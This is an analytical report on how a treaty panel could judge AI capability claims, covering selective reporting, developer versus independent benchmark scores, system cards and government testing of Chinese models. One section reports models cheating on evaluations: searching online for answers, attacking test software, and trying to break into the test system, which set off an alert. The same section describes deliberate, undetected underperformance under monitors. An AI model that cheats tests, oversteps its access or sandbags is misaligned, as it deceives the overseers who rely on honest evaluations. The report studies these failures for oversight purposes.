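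An adjudicator can use the table only if it knows how many set-ups the developer tried. The same problem arises in finance, where analysts test a trading strategy on past prices to see how it would have done. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, complain that analysts and academics rarely report how many configurations they tried, so investors can't tell a good strategy from a lucky one. In slides on the same work, Bailey gives a rule of thumb of at most seven variations of a strategy for two years of daily prices, and at most 45 for five years.

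### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-known AI example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The organisers use the votes to calculate a score for each model. In 2025, researchers published a critique of the site, which found that developers could privately test several versions of an unreleased model there, see the scores, and then release the version they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 by Google, and none by academic laboratories.

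The critics simulated the effect and estimated that a developer could gain around 100 points this way. In a small experiment, they also entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that the 100 points came from a spread of scores the critics had picked arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and it said this gain fades towards zero as people keep voting after a model's release. It denied favouring large companies, saying any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It also noted that the margins of error on the two identical copies overlapped.

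The organisers have the stronger case about the size of the gain. By the same arithmetic as above, a 100-point gain from ten or twenty versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of more than 50 points, while the organisers' estimate implies about 5. The critics gave margins of roughly 20 points either way for the identical copies. If those are the usual 95% intervals, two copies of one model would differ by about 12 points on average through luck alone, so a difference of 17 is not unusual. It still put the copies several places apart in the ranking because so many models had similar scores.

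*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the organisers' side, separates two effects that the simulation had combined. A developer that tries many versions may pick one that is truly better or one that was merely lucky. The organisers see no harm in developers picking a better version, since helping them find their best model is part of what a leaderboard is for, and collecting more votes removes the effect of luck.

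But neither point answers an objection from the software developer Simon Willison, who was disappointed that the organisers' first response did not address the scores of the withdrawn versions. Those scores, which remain hidden, would help outsiders judge how well a company is doing at building useful models. For a panel concerned with dangerous abilities, they could matter more than the published score. A company that built 27 versions may still have one on its servers that is far more capable than the one it released, and a treaty might well cover models that have been built but not released.

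Both sides had something at stake. The critics entered their test models through Cohere, a developer that competes with Meta and Google, and the organisers were defending their own website. In the site's current rules, the organisers concede part of the critics' case. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, developers may still test several private versions and withdraw them, and they receive the results privately. If a developer then releases one of these versions, its score is preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer can't stop the testing of a public model once it has begun.

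### One prompt among forty

Developers can also choose how to word a prompt, and researchers have measured how published scores compare with those from other wordings. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can search or sort texts by meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text. The standard collection of tests uses one instruction per task, and developers may supply their own.

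Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six models on 11 tasks. For each task, they had three language models write 15 instructions apiece from a description of it, then removed near-duplicates, leaving about 40. They checked a sample of 100 by hand and found all acceptable. They then ran every model with every instruction and looked at where the officially reported score fell among the results.

Most of the models had reported scores above the median, so more than half of the plausible instructions would have given a lower score. On a task sorting Amazon reviews, one model scored 0.958 with its best instruction and 0.808 with its worst, which was "Assign a category to this text:". When the researchers gave one mid-sized model its best instructions and left the others on their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When they chose the instructions for all six models, they could put any of the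 six first. Somebody who writes a comparison of several models can choose instructions this way, although no developer has that much control over its rivals.

The researchers don't accuse anyone of cheating. A developer may try a few instructions while building the model and report the one that worked. The study covers only small models, English texts and machine-written instructions, and embedding models are very different from systems that break into computer networks. It is good evidence that published scores lean this way, but weak evidence of how far scores lean elsewhere.

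Some of the reported scores were too low. Three models from the BGE family did much worse on several tasks than they would have with an ordinary instruction. Their default instruction, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:", was used even for judging the sentiment of tweets, which has nothing to do with searching. The developer presumably didn't want to look bad, so a capable model can score poorly without anyone intending it.

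### Why low scores are easier to select

Adding random error *e* to the earlier formula for a test score, in which *C* is the model's best possible performance and *g* the part that the testers failed to draw out, gives

*S* = *C* − *g* + *e*.

A developer that picks its highest score will tend to pick a set-up with a small *g* and a lucky *e*. The small *g* is appropriate, because a capability threshold concerns the best the model can do. Only the luck is misleading, and with a decent number of test problems it adds a few points. A developer that picks its lowest score gets an unlucky *e* and a large *g*, and it can keep increasing *g* with a weaker prompt, a smaller budget or a missing tool until the score reaches zero.

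The effect of *g* can easily be ten times that of luck, as in Riegler and colleagues' example of a model that gained about 60 points from a change of harness. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that on certain tasks the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version. They conclude that a claim about a model's ability is a claim about one test configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited that ability.

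When a developer is selling a model, market pressure gives some protection against an understated score, because customers would buy a rival's product and the developer's own sales staff would complain. But when the test is for a dangerous ability, a low score leads to a launch that draws little attention, and the people who might object don't have the model.

Some developers have promised to guard against this. One safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* commits the company to either fine-tuning the model for the ability being tested or prompting it well and giving it good tools, with the effort scaled to the resources of real attackers. The reviewers gave this part of the policy a score of 75% and wanted to know what resources the company thinks attackers have and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning. Without those amounts, a panel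 can't tell whether the company kept its promise.

### The record a panel would need

To detect this kind of selection, an adjudicator has to see the attempts that the developer didn't report. At present, it would often lack details even of the reported ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on how much AI helps people, lists what such studies often leave out, including the model's version, the prompts and settings, and departures from the original plan. Outsiders who can't obtain the model depend on logs, prompts and similar records to repeat a test.

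For the treaty case, the record should contain:

- every run, including trial runs and abandoned ones, with its date and score;
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on;
- the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget;
- partial successes, such as completing 20 steps of a 32-step attack;
- the runs that the testers threw out, and why;
- who decided to stop testing, when, and what the scores were at that point.

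The panel could first check where the published score ranks among all the scores. If it is the lowest of ten similar runs, the average would be a better estimate. If the set-ups differed in strength, the panel should have the strongest one rerun on new problems, much as Arena collects new votes after release. The rerun removes the luck that came from picking the highest score but keeps the benefit of the better set-up. Rerunning the developer's weak set-up would achieve nothing, because the model would be badly prompted again and would fail again.

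The order of the scores also matters. Suppose that the developer improved its set-up three times and the model scored 12%, 19%, 28% and 36%, after which testing stopped. The scores were still climbing, so the last one is weak evidence of how high they would have gone. Scores of 12%, 33%, 35% and 35% would be better evidence that the testers had found most of what the model could do. The reasons for throwing out runs are also worth checking. A crashed server is a good reason, but if the testers looked for errors in every success and accepted every failure without question, the remaining scores will be too low.

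Even a complete record leaves out the set-ups that nobody tried. If a developer never fine-tuned its model, the record will contain no fine-tuned results, even though the developer hid nothing. The panel also needs someone other than the developer to list the methods a capable attacker would use, so that it can compare them with the methods in the record.

It is harder to check that the record is complete, because the developer keeps it. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the FDA had received the plans before the trials began. No regulator holds a comparable file for AI tests, and this report later discusses whether registering them in advance would work. In the meantime, the panel could compare the record with the developer's computing logs and bills. Large test runs use a lot of computing power, which somebody has to pay for, so they would be harder to hide than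 small ones.

State B should have to produce the same record. Its ministry relied on private tests, and if it commissioned twelve and submitted only the most alarming, its report has the same defect as the developer's but is biased in the opposite direction. The outside team's limited access allowed only a few runs, which probably gave it less opportunity to select but also made its result less precise.

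## Do AI developers' results differ from independent ones?

One way to check developers' scores is to have someone else test the same models on the same questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects tests of AI models, did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and looked up the developer's published score for that model.

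| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
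| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But the standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance, was between 2 and 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to inflate its score by about four to six points for the gap to be significant.

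Averaging the eight gaps gives a more sensitive check:

mean gap = (1.2 + 1.7 − 0.2 + 2.8 + 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.4 − 2.7) / 8 ≈ 0.7 points

standard error = √(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7² + 2.7²) / 8 ≈ 1.0 point.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −1.2 to +2.5 points. The calculation is rough because it treats the developers' scores as exact and the errors as independent. It still rules out an average inflation of five or ten points on this test, but not one of a point or two.

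Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without that row, the average gap is 1.1 points, and six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's. This may reflect a slight upward bias in developers' scores, but seven models are too few to be sure.

A developer would also struggle to inflate its GPQA Diamond score by much without being caught, because the questions are fixed, each has four possible answers, and many outsiders run the test. The result is weaker evidence about tests that are hard to repeat.

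### A wider comparison and a larger gap

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a broader study by Sam Donahue for the SPAR research fellowship programme, covers 194 cases in which a developer and an outside tester scored the same model on the same benchmark (a standard test). The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap didn't differ significantly between American and Chinese developers, so a panel would have little reason to trust one country's companies more than the other's.

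The pairs are less cleanly matched than Epoch AI's. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model matched model and test names across three databases and helped to judge whether the two parties had used the same method. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data. Donahue's own audit of the study listed 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers.

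Even a perfectly measured gap would be hard to interpret. In the earlier formula, *S* = *C* − *g* + *e*, the model's best possible performance *C* cancels if two parties test the same model on the same questions. That leaves what each party failed to draw out (*g*) and luck (*e*):

*S*(developer) − *S*(outsider) = [*g*(outsider) − *g*(developer)] + [*e*(developer) − *e*(outsider)].

A developer can report a higher score than an independent evaluator because it reported its luckiest run, or because the evaluator elicited less of the model's ability. In the second case, the developer's score is closer to the model's true ability.

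Independent testers often get lower scores from a model than its developer does, and they aren't always at fault. Epoch AI, in an article on why benchmark scores differ, describes how companies that host other developers' models sometimes return empty or cut-off answers, or refuse requests because too many have arrived. A tester who counts these as wrong answers will report a score that is too low. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model through the test. On a popular coding test, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on another test between its own interface and the standard one.

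The same outside tester can get very different scores for one model depending on the test setup. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI, tested OpenAI's Astra with two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one from OpenAI, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. If OpenAI had published the higher score and ARC Prize only the lower, the difference would have looked like 37 points of inflation.

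Small gaps, however, mean very little. OpenAI changed several of Astra's published scores after the launch, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Most of the gaps in Epoch AI's table are no larger than that.

### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath test

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester concerns o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems curated by Epoch AI. Other models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI ran the test and found that o3 solved about 10%.

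OpenAI's involvement in the test made people more suspicious. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 still being finalised. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. Epoch AI therefore had a tie to OpenAI when it tested o3, but it still published a result that embarrassed its funder.

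There were at least three innocent reasons for the difference:

- **Model version.** OpenAI had tested a prerelease version in December. It confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April was not the one that ARC Prize had tested that month.
- **Computing effort.** BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means giving the model a lot of computing power to work on each problem. On ARC Prize's own test, the December version scored 75.7% within the usual budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.
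- **Question set.** The December figure may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

The change in questions probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained the smaller one, and o3 had failed every added problem, its score would still have been about 16%. The other changes, or luck, would have to account for the rest.

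OpenAI advertised its best-case figure, but in December it had also published a lower one that matched Epoch AI's later result. The lower figure showed roughly how the model performed under ordinary conditions.

Which score is right depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to buy access to o3 in April 2025 needed the independent score of 10%. A panel deciding whether a dangerous capability existed would have needed the developer's 25%. The independent score would have misled the panel more, because the December model already existed and a well-funded attacker could pay for the extra computing.

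The test itself was also flawed, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Such errors affect everyone who uses the questions, so comparing two parties' scores won't necessarily reveal them. Since o3 is long out of date, the episode is poor evidence of how developers behave today, but it still shows what to check when two scores disagree.

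### How often anyone can compare

Most published scores can't be compared with another party's score for the same model and benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a score from only one party.

The 98.2% shows how rarely a reader can check one party's score against another's. It isn't the share of scores that developers supplied, since many came from public leaderboards that outsiders run. The share of results that came only from the developer was highest for agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a long task with tools, at 15.1%.

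Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. They also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all the combinations that had more than one reporting party. People can therefore make AI scores look unreliable or reliable by choosing which figure to quote.

The 51.9% also counts disagreements in either direction, so it isn't a rate of exaggeration. Some of those disagreements may be due to chance, since two honest testers could easily get results that differ by more than the 5% threshold. Epoch AI found that one model's average on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% as it changed the prompts and settings, and it saw similar variation when it changed nothing.

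The most useful finding for a panel is that developers left out the basic settings someone would need to repeat their tests, such as the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. In 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, Reuel and colleagues found none of these settings in the developers' entries (0.0%) and 16.6% of them in the outsiders' entries.

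A score can be accurate even when its settings aren't reported. In Epoch AI's table, every developer's score on GPQA Diamond was close to the outside result, but GPQA Diamond is a simple test that doesn't depend much on the settings. A test of whether a model can break into a network depends heavily on the harness and on how long the model may keep trying. Every agentic benchmark result that Reuel and colleagues examined lacked the test plan and the limits on the model, regardless of who reported it.

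### Reports on dangerous abilities

These comparisons mainly concern scores that developers want to be high. A dispute over a threshold is more likely to depend on a developer's claim that a new model is not dangerous enough to restrict. Developers make that claim in a system card, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards.

In 2025 a critic reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and argued that their results mostly didn't support their conclusions. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and didn't explain what score would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind didn't compare its model with human experts on biology tests, so readers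 couldn't tell whether the scores were reassuring.

The critic also gave examples of weak elicitation. Meta had reported low scores on a set of cyberattack tests, but when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the success rate on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests couldn't have shown that. On a group of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a model that had earlier scored 0.51 in METR's testing, though Anthropic said the two scores weren't directly comparable. When Google DeepMind recalculated its score on its own AI research test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

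The critic admitted to choosing these examples, so they can't show how common the problem was. But in both comparisons with outsiders, the developer's score was lower, and the gap was far larger than the few points by which developers tended to score higher on ordinary benchmarks. Developers have an interest in low scores when a model is near a threshold, although carelessness or a lack of time could produce the same result.

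*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would deal with much of this. Developers would have to state, among other things, which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, how they elicited the model's performance, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong.

Some reports have improved since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the score the company considers notable on each of its automated tests for known biological weapons.

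| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | All 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to significantly help people with basic technical training, and it applied safeguards as though it could. That conclusion follows from the results. Anthropic also ran several tests on an earlier version without safeguards because the finished model tended to refuse, which is a common cause of misleadingly low scores.

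A panel would find the negative result harder to assess. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Its reasons included the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. But the same document also describes an exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, in which general biologists and plant-disease specialists both used the model. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic says it holds its judgement "with some uncertainty". In June, it had called the same judgement about an earlier model "much less clear" than before.

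The expert ratings also varied. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. A panel that saw only the average would not see this disagreement.

Anthropic is more specific about whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its research staff. It says a model that could do so would score at least 85% on a test of diagnosing real engineering problems at the company, and it counts Mythos 5.1's result as evidence that the model can't. McCaslin and colleagues asked for this kind of statement. But the test is built from Anthropic's own code, logs and internal messages, so outsiders can't easily repeat it.

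The system card also gives a reason to be cautious about small score differences. Anthropic had recently updated the software for the virology questions. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 under the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower under the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Both models were well above the expert average of 0.221 under either version, but the update could have changed whether they passed a threshold of 0.57.

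### What outsiders have tested

The best recent comparison on cyberattacks involves Astra, which OpenAI placed at its own Critical level. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, got results broadly similar to OpenAI's. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products.

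However, Irregular was slightly more cautious than OpenAI. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular wrote that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra did break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network, but the targets were different, so the two findings may be compatible. Irregular sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, and Astra solved 39% of the "hard" ones but only 30% of the "medium" ones, so the labels are not a precise guide to how strong a defence the model can beat.

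These tests support a developer that had already said its model was over the threshold. Outside checks are less thorough for claims that a model is below one. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 says METR's findings were consistent with its conclusion that the model can't yet automate AI research. METR had access to the model for ten working days and ran a few tests, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also said its work "was not meant to verify claims" about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. A panel should therefore not count METR's assessment as an independent repeat of Anthropic's tests.

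Outsiders also often run different tests from developers, which makes their results hard to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes five of the company's own cyber evaluations and the UK institute's tests on simulated networks. Having both gives readers more evidence about the model, but they can't estimate any bias in Anthropic's results by comparing the scores.

Outsiders may also be unable to repeat a developer's test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and said that Anthropic disclosed more than either about whether test questions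 had leaked into its training data.

Outsiders have checked many scores that developers want to be high, and on simple tests their results closely match the developers'. They have seldom repeated the tests behind a developer's claim that a model is below a danger threshold, though a treaty panel would need those checks most. Close agreement on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence about such claims, because the developer may want a low score on the danger tests, and those tests leave much more room for choice.

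Reuel and colleagues found that only 0.8% of the results on safety benchmarks came from the developer alone, which seems to contradict this. But a public safety benchmark often measures something like whether a model refuses a harmful request, which anyone with access to the model can check. It usually can't show how much a determined expert could get from the model with its safeguards off. Agentic benchmarks come closer to testing that, and they had the highest share of results from the developer alone.

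### When the model misleads every tester

Two parties can also agree because the model has misled them both. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Every model the institute checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the software running the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%.

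In one case, the institute had set up a test wrongly, so the model couldn't solve it. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing system. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was not a reliable check. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The institute uses an automated monitor and has people review the transcripts. It says that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in its published results. But it reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

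Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, but a model that recognised a test could also do badly on purpose. In experiments where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. The experiments don't show that it does this unprompted. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance, though this is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring could detect it.

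If a model raises or lowers both parties' scores by the same amount, that amount cancels out of the difference between them, just as *C* did. The developer and the outside team could therefore report the same wrong score. The panel should have someone read the transcripts of the runs that matter most to the case, checking the successes for shortcuts and the failures for signs that the model never properly tried.

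## Can a government's tests be treated as independent?

A government laboratory can often run tests that other outsiders can't, because it may have skilled staff, a large computing budget and a copy of the model with its safeguards off. It also needs no fee from the developer. In a dispute between a company and its regulator, such a laboratory could be independent enough. But in the dispute between State A and State B, each government laboratory belongs to one of the parties.

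The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is independent of the companies it tests but has a national mission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, lists its duties, which include evaluating the systems of the United States and its "adversaries", guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Even if CAISI's scientists are scrupulous, their employer has a stake in how Chinese models score.

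### What CAISI found in Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

The scores support this for some abilities. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5% and the best DeepSeek model solved 40.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best American model scored 90.2% and the DeepSeek model scored 89.0%.

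Those figures come from a table in CAISI's next evaluation, of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek's. That description fits the average gain of about four points across the eight tests. It fits less well with the result on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, where the score rose from 36.7% to 50.5%. A panel applying a cyber threshold would care more about the CVE-Bench result than the average.

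### How CAISI arrived at eight months

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, since it performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

Most of this disagreement is about which tests to use. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, the science test that Epoch AI used to check developers' claims, and didn't accuse the company of inventing results. The table below compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on all nine of CAISI's tests.

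| Test | Are the questions public? | V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No; ARC Prize holds them | 46 | 63 | −17 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No; CAISI built it | 44 | 60 | −16 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes; CAISI built it | 32 | 46 | −14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74 | 79 | −5 |
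| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 95 | +1 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 74 | 72 | +2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 94 | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97 | 92 | +5 |

V4 Pro trailed by an average of 15.7 points on the first three tests and led by 0.7 points on the other six. The case for a long lag therefore depends heavily on those three tests. Two aren't public, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the third from only some of the tasks.

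To combine the tests, CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that

odds that the model solves the task = e^(*θ* − *δ*).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the successes and failures. CAISI rated V4 Pro's ability at 800, give or take 28, and Opus 4.6's at 999, give or take 27. That gap means Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solved it half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 76% of the time. CAISI compared these ratings with those of earlier American models to calculate the lag.

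The margin of 28 doesn't cover the choice of tests or their weights. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to the tests within each field. Under those weights, the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst carry half the total weight of the nine in the table. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 7.7 points with this weighting and by 4.8 points in a plain average of the nine tests, which is also a reasonable method.

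CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance and didn't choose them based on results. That would rule out the crudest kind of selection, but its report doesn't cite a public copy of the commitment. DeepSeek also chose the benchmarks in its own report, so neither list was a neutral sample of what the models could do.

A treaty panel also can't tell from a lag alone whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is a fixed level of ability. A model eight months behind the leader is above that level if the leader crossed it nine months ago.

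### Tests that outsiders can't see

Critics of private tests object that outsiders can't check whether the questions are sensible, the marking is right or the software favours one company's models, so they have to trust a state with a stake in the answer. Defenders usually reply that published questions leak into training data, and that V4 Pro's weaker scores on unseen tests are therefore closer to its real ability.

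Both arguments have merit, and CAISI's next report includes an example that supports the objectors. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that CAISI used a prompt supplied by the Chinese model's developer for mathematics tests, and that scores were 5–10% lower without it. But a developer can't recommend a prompt for a test it has never seen, so a low score on a private test may reflect a weakness in the model or only a poor match between the model and the set-up.

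Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. In its report, CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, "an uncontaminated CAISI-created software-engineering benchmark". Z.ai could not examine that result, although CAISI has promised a fuller description of PortBench.

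A test can be kept secret without being controlled by one government. ARC Prize, which is not involved in the rivalry between the two states, holds the ARC-AGI-2 questions and could score a disputed run itself. If State B relied on a private test, the panel could ask its own experts to inspect the questions under seal, run the test on both sides' models, and try the prompts each developer recommends.

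The gap also appears on a test that anyone can run. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

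The same report shows why a ranking can mislead a panel. UK AISI and CAISI described Kimi K3 as performing significantly below the strongest American models in a 32-step simulated network attack, where it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for those models. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If the threshold is whether a model *can* carry out such an attack unaided, that single success counts for more than the average.

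### Do other testers agree?

A second government checked V4 Pro, but only on cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones, which outsiders can access only through the developer, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI, which is not a government body, made a similar estimate for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

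| Tester | Model | Evidence | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, as read by CAISI | V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All fields | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tests | About 4 |
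| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |

The rows cover different models and abilities, so they can't isolate an American bias, but CAISI's figures don't stand out from the British ones. Both institutes picked the same American model, Opus 4.6, as the closest match for GLM-5.2's cyber skills. UK AISI's two estimates for GLM-5.2 came from different kinds of test and differ by nearly three months, so the kind of test mattered as much as who ran it.

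Agreement between these two institutes is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected testers. The institutes belong to allied governments, share methods and run tests together, so they could share a mistake. UK AISI also says its set-up probably slightly understates the capabilities of open-weight models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

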